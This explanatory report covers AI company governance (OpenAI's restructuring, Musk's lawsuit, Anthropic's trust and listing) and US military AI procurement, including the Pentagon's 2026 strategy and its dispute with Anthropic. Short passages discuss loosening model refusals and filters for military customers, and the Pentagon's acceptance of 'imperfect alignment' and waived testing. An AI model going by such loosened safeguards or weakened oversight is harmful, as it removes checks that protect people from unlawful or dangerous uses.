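This is probably the clearest case of a legal structure stopping something investors wanted. But it is weak evidence that non-profit boards can restrain the pursuit of profit, because OpenAI's own board had supported the plan. Public officials stopped it, and they had the authority to intervene because OpenAI had started as a charity.

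OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. Before then, Microsoft's profit rights were equivalent to about 32.5% of the for-profit arm, excluding the latest funding rounds. The non-profit controlled that arm and had a claim on whatever remained above the profit caps, but had no fixed percentage. Afterwards the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares, then worth $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

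OpenAI has sold new shares since then, so both percentages are probably lower now. At the $852 billion valuation that SFist gives for May 2026, an undiluted 26% stake would be worth about $222 billion. It is hard to judge whether the Foundation got a fair price. It gave up a claim on everything above the caps, which might have been worth nothing or almost the whole company, and received a large stake that has value now.

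The attorneys general let the deal go ahead on several conditions:

- The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can stop the company from releasing a model. The committee's chair can observe meetings of the company's board but cannot be a member of it.
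- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The condition on safety questions is stricter than the ordinary law for public benefit corporations, which only requires directors to balance different interests. However, when the deal closed, the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves, because all of them except the committee's chair also sat on the company's board.

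OpenAI's managers announced the 2026 training pauses and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and no public evidence shows that the committee had to order these measures. Its veto may still have influenced the managers, who would have had a reason to act first if they expected it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Greg Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity". He wanted the court to unwind the 2025 restructuring, remove Altman and award $150 billion in damages, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. (SFist puts the damages at between $79 billion and $134 billion.)

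On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The time limit was three years for the claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. The jurors took less than two hours, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding at once. On the same grounds, she dismissed a claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict left open whether OpenAI and Microsoft broke antitrust law when they raised money.

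The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI was entitled to move its work and assets into a for-profit company. But the case suggests that private lawsuits are a poor way to enforce a charitable mission. Musk argued that he did not understand the full extent of the change until 2023, while OpenAI argued that he should have known years earlier. When a charity changes in small steps, a donor may be unable to show much harm until the deadline for suing has passed. The judge was also very reluctant to undo the work of public officials, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. That leaves most of the enforcement to the attorneys general of two states, who are elected politicians with many other duties.

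### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and gave a trust partial control of Anthropic's board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust's Class T share lets them elect and remove four directors. The founders' company can use its Class F share to decide who fills the other three seats.

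The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. They would have to persuade their four directors to do it, or replace those directors with people who would.

The trust can temporarily lose even this indirect power by leaving a board seat empty. On 7 October 2026, one of its four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The other six directors were three chosen by the trust, the two Amodei siblings and one elected by investors. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive broke ties. So while the seat stayed empty, the trust's directors could not outvote the others, even though the trust had the right to a majority. The trustees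 could fix this by filling the seat.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell who can override the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but did not say how large. The charter that loops examined contained no such override. It allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders agreed. Any power to dissolve the trust without the trustees' consent must therefore be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

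The listing changed the balance of power again. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes on a few special matters but no financial rights. They receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. If this reading is right, Anthropic's founders and employees could overrule the trust by voting, without having to threaten to leave as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 to make their board back down.

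The prospectus also covers what happens as the founders disagree or depart:

- Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to Popular AI. Public investors could then decide the outcome.
- The Class F share eventually expires, once most of the founders have gone, and the Class E shares expire with it. thezvi expects the trust to run the company after that.
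- The board will then split into three groups with three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). An investor who won every vote in one year could replace only about a third of the directors.
- If somebody with no commitment to the mission got hold of the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

These rules protect Anthropic from investors much better than they protect the public from Anthropic's founders. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some independence rules. The Standard reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on the nominations and governance committee. The trust still chooses its own four directors, but Amodei helps run the nomination process for a board that is supposed to supervise her. thezvi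 also doubts that the trust is the right kind of check, since it looks to him like a body for general good governance rather than AI safety.

There is no public example of the trust blocking a profitable decision. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in February 2026, and the trustees did not publicly object. The company did hold back Mythos and delay its next pretraining run, but Amodei explained both as the company's own policy, and nobody has suggested that the trust forced them.

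The structure clearly did make such decisions safer for managers. Anthropic warned investors that its choices may conflict with the company's "short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Shareholders who dislike a six-week delay can sell, but they can't elect a board that would reverse it.

A lot then depends on what the founders want. They hold about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Excluding options and notes that haven't yet become shares, their holding is about an eighth. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens the personal motive for profit but doesn't remove it. The remaining fifth would still be worth about $30 billion, and a founder may also want the charities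 to have more money.

### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google DeepMind has neither a trust nor a non-profit above it, although its founders wanted something similar. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more autonomy. They had discussed a legal structure used by non-profit groups, because they thought a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks without granting the autonomy they sought, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain.

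Timing explains a good deal about how these efforts turned out. DeepMind's founders asked for independence after they had sold the company to Google and Google was paying for its research, so they had little to bargain with except the threat to leave. Anthropic's founders designed their trust while investors were still competing to invest. But acting early is not enough, since OpenAI's founders also wrote their limits before most of the money arrived and had to renegotiate them when they needed more.

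### Control by one person at Meta and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX can each outvote all the other shareholders combined. This control can free a company from pressure for quick profits. Meta has lost more than $60 billion on virtual reality and related products since 2020, and Zuckerberg could carry on despite investors' complaints because they could not outvote him.

The same freedom lets a founder ignore shareholders who want more caution. Activist shareholders raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, but the company pushed back, and the founder's votes protected management from them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times.

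Musk's company xAI also shows how easily a controlling owner can drop a public purpose. It started in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form much like Delaware's public benefit corporation. It had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. CNBC did not report the change until August 2025.

Anthropic's founders share a similar block of votes. If all seven are still there, four must agree on how to use the Class F share, whereas Musk can decide alone. Requiring a majority gives some protection against one person's bad judgement, but less against a mistake that close colleagues share, and some of the seven have worked together for more than a decade.

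### Do directors answer only to shareholders?

Sceptics of all these devices argue that directors serve whoever can elect, dismiss and sue them. In an ordinary company only the shareholders can do these things, so a charter's commitments to humanity change little. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, has made this argument about corporate law in general. A Delaware court gave it some support in 2010, when it struck down a takeover defence that the founder of the website Craigslist, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, had adopted against eBay, a minority shareholder. They wanted to protect the site's community-minded culture, but the court held that directors of a for-profit company can't use such a defence for a purpose unrelated to shareholder value.

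Defenders reply that courts seldom interfere. Under the business judgement rule, judges presume that directors who informed themselves and had no conflict of interest acted for the good of the company. A board that delays a model can argue that an accident would bring lawsuits, drive away customers and invite regulation, and a court would almost certainly accept this. Newmark and Buckmaster lost partly because they gave no convincing business reason. Even an ordinary company can therefore spend a lot on safety if its directors want to.

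A public benefit corporation gives directors still more freedom, because they no longer have to present every sacrifice of profit as good for shareholders in the long run. But outsiders get almost no enforceable rights. A person harmed by the company's AI, for example, could not sue over the balancing duty without owning shares. Delaware law lets shareholders sue over it if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. For Anthropic, $2 million was about 24,000 shares at the offer price, so thousands of investors could probably qualify. A shareholder who sued would probably lose, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could have approved.

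So the public benefit form helps directors who want to give up profit for safety, but does little to make other directors do so. A company can also abandon the form fairly easily. Since 2020 Delaware has required only board approval and a majority of shareholder votes, unless the charter sets a higher bar. At Anthropic, the trust's directors and the founders would normally both have to agree, which is a better safeguard than most public benefit corporations have.

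The sceptics' argument also doesn't fit OpenAI or Anthropic very well, because ordinary shareholders don't choose most of the directors at either company. But the directors still depend on investors, because a company that must keep raising money has to offer terms that investors will accept, whoever appoints its board. OpenAI gave up its profit caps under that kind of pressure. Anthropic is in a stronger position for now. According to The Tech Portal, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, before raising any money from the public, although its computing bills will use up a lot of that.

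## How does military funding shape which AI is built?

Until the 1990s the Pentagon influenced AI mainly by paying for research, often when few others would. Today it mainly buys models that companies built for other customers and pays to adapt them. It therefore has much less say over what a frontier model can do, but it can still affect how a model behaves, how fast the armed forces get it and which companies do well.

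### Open-ended grants in the 1960s

The US federal government has supplied the vast majority of the money for university research in computing, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999). In AI, most of it came from DARPA and other parts of the Pentagon, according to a National Academies history of the field. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is the Pentagon's office for risky long-term research and was called ARPA until 1972.

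ARPA began funding computing on a large scale after it hired the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider in 1962 to run a new computing office. He and his successors funded a few strong groups, mainly at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and largely let them choose their own problems. MIT received about $2 million in 1963 for a project that covered AI and time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once.

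Much of this work was also useful outside the armed forces. For example, ARPA funded Shakey, a robot in California that could find its way around a few rooms. The robot would have been no use to a soldier, but the Shakey researchers also invented A*, a method of finding the shortest route through a network. Programmers still use A* in video games and navigation software.

In 1969 Congress passed an amendment by Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, that barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress softened the wording a year later, but DARPA's managers kept asking what each project would do for the armed forces. It's hard to say how much the amendment caused this, because the Vietnam War was also squeezing research budgets.

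### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme to develop "machine intelligence" at a cost of about $1 billion. It paid for faster chips and new computer designs and promised each of the main services its own application, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy software to help commanders manage a battle.

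These showcases were partly a way to get funding. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought that phrases like "technology base" meant little to people outside computing. He wanted to tell them which new weapons a commander would get, and by what date. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* quotes this account from *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the standard history of the programme.

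The showcases delivered much less than DARPA had promised:

- **Autonomous land vehicle.** By 1987 it could follow a test road at up to about 20 kilometres an hour, but shadows and changes in the light confused it. The Army never put it into service.
- **Pilot's associate.** Contractors demonstrated it in flight simulators. No operational fighter carried it.
- **Battle management.** This got closest to real use. The Navy installed software at its Pacific Fleet headquarters that tracked which ships were ready and suggested replacements for those that were not.

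The less glamorous part of the programme probably mattered more. DARPA supported early parallel computers, which split a calculation among thousands of simple processors, and today's AI chips rely on the same general idea. It also paid for computer vision research at Carnegie Mellon, where in 1989 a student trained a small neural network to steer a van.

In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Gwern calls the results of the Strategic Computing Initiative mixed and suggests that many of its goals were premature. If that is right, more money or better management in the 1980s wouldn't have produced a useful self-driving vehicle.

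### Which kind of funding produced general advances?

The 1960s grants and the Strategic Computing showcases fit fairly well with the idea that open-ended grants produce general advances and military targets produce narrow systems. The pilot's associate and the Navy's software relied heavily on rules that engineers had written for one task, and those rules were of little use for anything else.

But some later DARPA programmes had specific goals and still produced general advances. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle finished a long desert course fastest, because Congress wanted the armed forces to have unmanned vehicles. No vehicle finished, and the best covered about 12 kilometres. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and the leader of the winning team later started Google's self-driving car project. Another DARPA programme, which aimed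 to build an office assistant that learns, led to Apple's Siri.

The target in 2004 was about as specific as the Army's had been in 1983. The difference was that DARPA left the method open, many teams competed, and sensors and computers had improved a great deal in twenty years. So freedom over methods seems to matter more than freedom over goals, and good timing may matter more than either. (This is a small sample, and people remember the 1960s grants that led somewhere better than the ones that didn't.)

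### Why the Pentagon now adapts commercial models

DARPA could steer AI in the field's early decades because it supplied so much of the money. Companies now spend far more on frontier AI than the Pentagon does, so the Pentagon has to start from what those companies build for programmers and office workers.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and described its approach as "commercial-first". The companies would build prototypes of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, for both combat and administration.

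Defence money still pays for systems that few civilians want, such as software that guides a drone when the enemy jams its radio. Most of these systems are built for narrow tasks. For general-purpose AI, the Pentagon mostly connects commercial models to military data, adjusts them for military tasks and approves them for military networks.

### The strategy of January 2026

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026 on AI strategy, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and named seven "Pace-Setting Projects" (Department of War, 2026). Each project has a single leader who reports progress monthly and had six months to give a first demonstration.

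| Project | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Pairing combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | AI agents that help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations, to stay ahead of enemies that also have AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence about an enemy into weapons within hours |
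| Project Grant | Using AI to make deterrence more active (the memorandum gives little detail) |
| GenAI.mil | Giving leading commercial models to three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

None of the seven projects, as Hegseth described them, would train a new frontier model. He also wrote that the department would take advantage of the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into AI. A classified annex covers other projects, so the public list may be incomplete.

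GenAI.mil is the project most staff will encounter. By May 2026, more than 1.3 million of the three million staff (over 40%) had used it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). The figure does not show how often they use it or for what.

#### New models within 30 days

Hegseth ordered the CDAO to arrange with suppliers to get the latest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. He made this a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that can't deliver that fast is at a disadvantage when it bids.

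This rewards developers for making their systems easy to replace and for keeping staff and approved computers ready for each release. It also leaves little time for independent testing. Users often discover a new model's odd behaviour in the weeks after its release, which is when the Pentagon would be installing it.

#### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. His list of "blockers" includes rules on data sharing, contracting and hiring. It also includes testing and "authorizations to operate", in which an official formally accepts the security risk of running a system on a military network.

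Hegseth told officials to weigh such risks as if the country were at war. "We must accept", he wrote, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, a word Pentagon officials also use for agreement between offices. Most people who work in AI would read it in the technical sense, in which case he was telling his staff to field systems that might not do what their users want.

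#### Model objectivity

The CDAO had 90 days to create benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would be another primary criterion for buying AI. Hegseth objected to models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. The law firm McCarter & English (2026) advises companies selling AI to the federal government to be ready to show that their products are neutral, since the administration now wants all the AI it buys to be "unbiased".

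A benchmark for factual accuracy would be uncontroversial, but if it includes political questions, its results depend on who decides the right answers. Developers can train a separate model for the government, but changing the one that everybody uses is often cheaper. A test that the Pentagon designs for its own purchases could therefore affect the answers that civilians get.

Hegseth wanted AI models to be free from company rules as well as objective. In a 12 January speech quoted by LexBlog, he said, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars." The memorandum gave officials 180 days to add an any-lawful-use clause to all contracts for AI services. The clause lets the buyer use a model for any lawful purpose, regardless of the developer's usage policy. It led to the dispute with Anthropic.

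### Is oversight an obstacle?

Critics who specialise in government contract law object that the memorandum presents speed and oversight as a simple trade-off. Testing and security approval used to be the baseline for any new system, but officials can now negotiate them away. They also point out that nobody has told contracting officers how to judge "model objectivity", and that an any-lawful-use clause shifts risk management from the company to the government.

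Their most practical objection is about staff. The Pentagon has given officials more discretion to waive requirements, but retirements, buyouts and job cuts have been reducing the number of experienced buyers who know which ones are safe to waive.

Congress may weaken the same checks. Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that a defence policy bill would cut back the cost data that suppliers must disclose and the tests of whether products do what their sellers claim.

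The department argues that military AI is a race and that delay leads to deaths. The memorandum says that a force working with models "months or years old" will lose to one that updates faster, and that small competing teams learn more from a few days of field use than from years of planning. Newer models also tend to make fewer mistakes, so a slow approval process can leave soldiers with a worse system than the public has.

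This is a good argument for an assistant that summarises emails, because its mistakes usually do little harm and somebody will notice them. It is much less convincing for the Agent Network, which extends to choosing and striking targets. Hegseth ordered all seven projects to measure speed, usage and effect on the mission, but he didn't ask for a count of errors or accidents. He also said that future funding would depend mainly on usage and effect, which gives project leaders a reason to get as many people as possible using their systems.

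### What the contracts ask for

The contracts with the four developers were secret until a news organisation's lawsuit forced the government to release more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes agreements that go well beyond selling software.

All four contracts let the Pentagon and the developers share information with each other. The Pentagon can give developers test data for military tasks, and can brief them on its missions and on threats to "inform development / release of technologies". The developers give the Pentagon access to their best models, predictions of what future models will do, and advice on its AI strategy, and they take part in war games. The contracts' stated goal is to repeatedly refine frontier models for uses such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous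 systems.

The phrase about development and release is probably the most relevant to which AI gets built, because it shows that the Pentagon wanted to influence developers' plans before they had a product to sell. But the released pages do not show whether any company changed a model or a release date because of a briefing.

The developers also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. She thinks such forecasts tend to dwell on arms races and speculative catastrophes, a focus that suits the companies, and she would prefer independent assessment. The Pentagon should consult the developers, who know their unreleased models better than anyone else, but it should also consult others.

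A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract lets the company place its engineers with military units, including the combatant commands that run operations. Engineers who watch officers struggle with a model learn what to fix, and this may shape later versions more than a formal specification does. The government blacked out the amendment's entire section on oversight of the system. The Intercept found no such section in the xAI and Google documents, though it was still waiting for those companies' contracts for classified networks.

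### Why would an army want an AI that rarely refuses?

The most controversial document is a version of OpenAI's contract that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions for making nerve gas. Many also run separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers. A developer can reduce refusals by retraining the model, changing its standing instructions or loosening the filters.

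OpenAI denies that it agreed to the request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had asked only for final contracts and that none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document containing the request was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI said the document was an earlier draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had removed it.

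OpenAI's explanation still confirms that the Pentagon made the request. The public can't see an unredacted copy of the final contract, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI ever accepted the request.

Military buyers have good reasons to want models that rarely refuse requests. Ordinary military work resembles much of what civilian models are trained to avoid. A medic may need to know how a nerve agent affects the body, an analyst may have to translate a conversation about planting a bomb, and a planner may ask how to destroy a bridge. A model that refuses such requests is useless for the job, and one that refuses unpredictably is worse, because people may be relying on it when it stops helping.

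A target for the refusal rate is flawed because it treats all refusals alike. If a model refuses 50 of every 1,000 requests and 45 of those refusals are mistakes, fixing the mistakes would cut the rate from 5% to 0.5%. Reducing it further would require making the model comply with the other five requests, which may have come from people planning a crime or seeking help with an unlawful order. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and an AI system that never refuses would remove one possible check on such orders.

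A better contract would set a separate measure for mistaken refusals. This is harder than counting all refusals, because somebody has to decide which requests the model should have refused, and the Pentagon and the developer may disagree.

Even without such a clause, developers sell models that refuse less. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a family of models for national security customers, and advertised that they refused less often when handling classified material. It listed them among the products it would bring to its Pentagon award. Military demand had therefore already changed how some versions of frontier models behave. Permissive versions also create a security risk, because anyone who stole their weights would get a model with fewer safeguards.

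### Can $200 million steer a company this large?

The Department of Defense initially committed far less money than the awards' headline values. Its *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's agreement at $200 million, with only $1,999,998, or 1%, committed at the time of the award. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, still showed about $2.0 million committed on 31 March 2026. Anthropic's award also began with $1,999,998 committed, according to HigherGov.

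OpenAI's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year when it won the award, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025). At that rate, the company took in $2 million in less than two hours. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million over two years, it would have added only about 1% to OpenAI's annual revenue.

OpenAI has defence income beyond the $2.0 million. US Cyber Command gave it a separate agreement worth $3.5 million in October 2025, according to HigherGov, and payments for classified work may not appear in a public database. Contracts also commonly have less money committed than their ceilings allow. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* counts $7.2 billion committed on federal AI contracts with a potential value of $91.8 billion.

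The four ceilings add up to $800 million, not far below the entire budget of the Strategic Computing Initiative, unadjusted for inflation. That budget made DARPA one of the most important funders of AI in the 1980s. Today a similar sum would not be enough to get a frontier developer to train a different kind of model, because commercial customers would pay it far more for the model it was going to train anyway.

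The military can influence smaller companies more easily. Reflection AI, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, signed an agreement with the Pentagon in May 2026, before it had released any model. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* connects the choice of Reflection and the chip company Nvidia to official interest in American open models, whose weights a buyer can inspect and modify without asking the developer. If the Pentagon buys many of these models, investors will have more reason to fund companies that publish their weights, so even a small amount of military money could affect which kinds of model are built.

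### Influence beyond the payments

Developers have offered their AI to the government for almost nothing. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, according to the GSA (2025), the agency that does much of the government's buying. OpenAI made a similar offer that month. Both companies presumably expect to gain something besides the fee.

A developer that builds a prototype for the military may later win a much larger contract. The 2025 awards are "other transaction agreements", flexible contracts that Congress created for research and prototypes. If the Pentagon chose the developer competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can legally award that developer a production contract without another competition. So a developer may design a cheap prototype around what the military wants because it could lead to years of sales.

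Access to classified networks also gives a company an advantage, because staff need security clearances, the computers must meet special standards, and approval can take a long time. In February 2026, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, which it reached through the data company Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

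That lead did not last long, because by 1 May eight other companies had agreed to supply classified networks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the Pentagon wanted more suppliers after the dispute with Anthropic. A government that controls entry to a market can give a supplier an advantage and remove it within months, so every supplier has a reason to stay on good terms with that government.

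The need for secure computing favours the large cloud companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle already run data centres that meet the Pentagon's security standards, and TechSpot notes that the Pentagon can run AI there without building everything from scratch. A model developer without such data centres usually has to work through one of these companies.

Data may become more valuable. The Pentagon has two decades of records from combat and intelligence operations, which Hegseth said no other military can match. He ordered officials who refuse to share data with the CDAO to justify the refusal within seven days. A developer that could train on such records would probably get better at military planning. It might not improve its commercial models much, because it couldn't put secrets into a product that anyone can query.

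Defence work can also help or harm a company's reputation. A Pentagon contract can reassure banks and other cautious customers that a product is secure. But the Los Angeles Times reports that in April 2026 hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to reject classified work, partly because they would have no way of knowing about harmful uses. AI researchers are scarce and can easily change jobs, so their objections may influence a developer more than a $200 million contract does.

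Companies influence the Pentagon too. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* observes that industry leaders increasingly help make policy on buying, testing and overseeing technologies in which they have a financial stake. The developers' contracted work includes commenting on the Pentagon's AI strategy.

### Who owns what they build together?

The Pentagon wants the rights it needs to use, maintain, repair and upgrade an AI system for as long as it is in service. Without them, the armed forces could come to depend on a system that only one company can fix. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the department's August 2025 guidance on these rights.

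Under the standard defence rules, the government's rights to software depend mainly on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for all the development, it can use, change and share the software without limit. If the company shared the cost, the government can normally use the software for its own purposes but not commercially. For commercial software that a company developed with its own money, the government generally accepts the company's usual licence. Other transaction agreements mostly fall outside these rules, so each developer could negotiate its own terms in 2025.

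These categories are hard to apply to AI. Suppose OpenAI trains a general model with its own money, and the Pentagon then pays to train it further on classified reports. The Pentagon gets a new set of weights, but nearly everything the new model can do comes from the original. If the Pentagon owned the new weights outright, it would have a copy of OpenAI's main product. If it owned nothing, it would have to pay for the extra training again whenever it changed supplier.

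To reduce this dependence, Hegseth's memorandum requires modular systems, with interfaces that let another company replace a part without the original contractor's help. The Pentagon can then replace a model while keeping its own data, tests and the software around the model. Developers would probably accept that more readily than giving up their weights. They also have a strong reason to train their general models entirely with their own money and keep Pentagon-funded work in a separate layer, which limits how much military funding can change the models that everyone else uses.

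## Who decides what an armed force may do with a company's AI model?

A developer can refuse to sell its AI model to an armed force, write limits on its use into the contract, or train the model to turn down certain requests. Between 2018 and 2025, large American developers dropped many of their limits on military use. Anthropic kept two, and its dispute with the Pentagon led to two federal court rulings that are hard to reconcile.

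### How companies relaxed their limits

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Business Law Today quotes a PBS report that describes Google's part as labelling things in the footage, such as cars, buildings and people. Those labels can also help an operator choose targets for a drone strike, although the software itself didn't fire anything.

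In spring 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Google told staff in June that it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out using its AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The principles still allowed work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

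The protest changed Google's business much more than it changed the Pentagon's plans. Other contractors took over the work, and in 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven software.

OpenAI's usage policy (its rules on what customers may do with its models) banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The company replaced the ban with a general rule against harming people, which still prohibited developing or using weapons. It explained that the old wording had ruled out projects it approved of, such as work with DARPA on cybersecurity. By the end of 2024, OpenAI was working with Anduril on defences against drones.

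Meta's rules for its Llama models also banned military use. In November 2024 it made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military purposes. Meta said it had not authorised this, but it had already published the weights and could not take them back.

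Google removed its list of forbidden AI uses in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but these commitments do not rule out weapons. Staff also had less influence by then, and Google signed an agreement for classified work in April 2026 despite their objections.

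### What Anthropic refused to allow

Most of the facts of the Anthropic dispute are uncontested and appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than the public gets, and by January 2026 these allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But the terms always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding.

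In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon insisted that Claude be available "for all lawful uses", and Hegseth extended that demand to all AI suppliers in his January 2026 memorandum. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for use in weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. Its argument on surveillance was that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". A maker is in a good position to judge how well its product works, but a company has no special expertise in what the law ought to forbid.

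Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged drafts from December until early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

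The Pentagon also had grievances. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since allowing exceptions is more generous than a flat ban, but a military planner would understandably dislike having to call a supplier during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designations, Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

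### The designations of March 2026

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this wider boycott.

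Hegseth made the formal determinations on 3 March under two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from a defence bill for 2011 and protects sensitive military computer systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers federal agencies more generally. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

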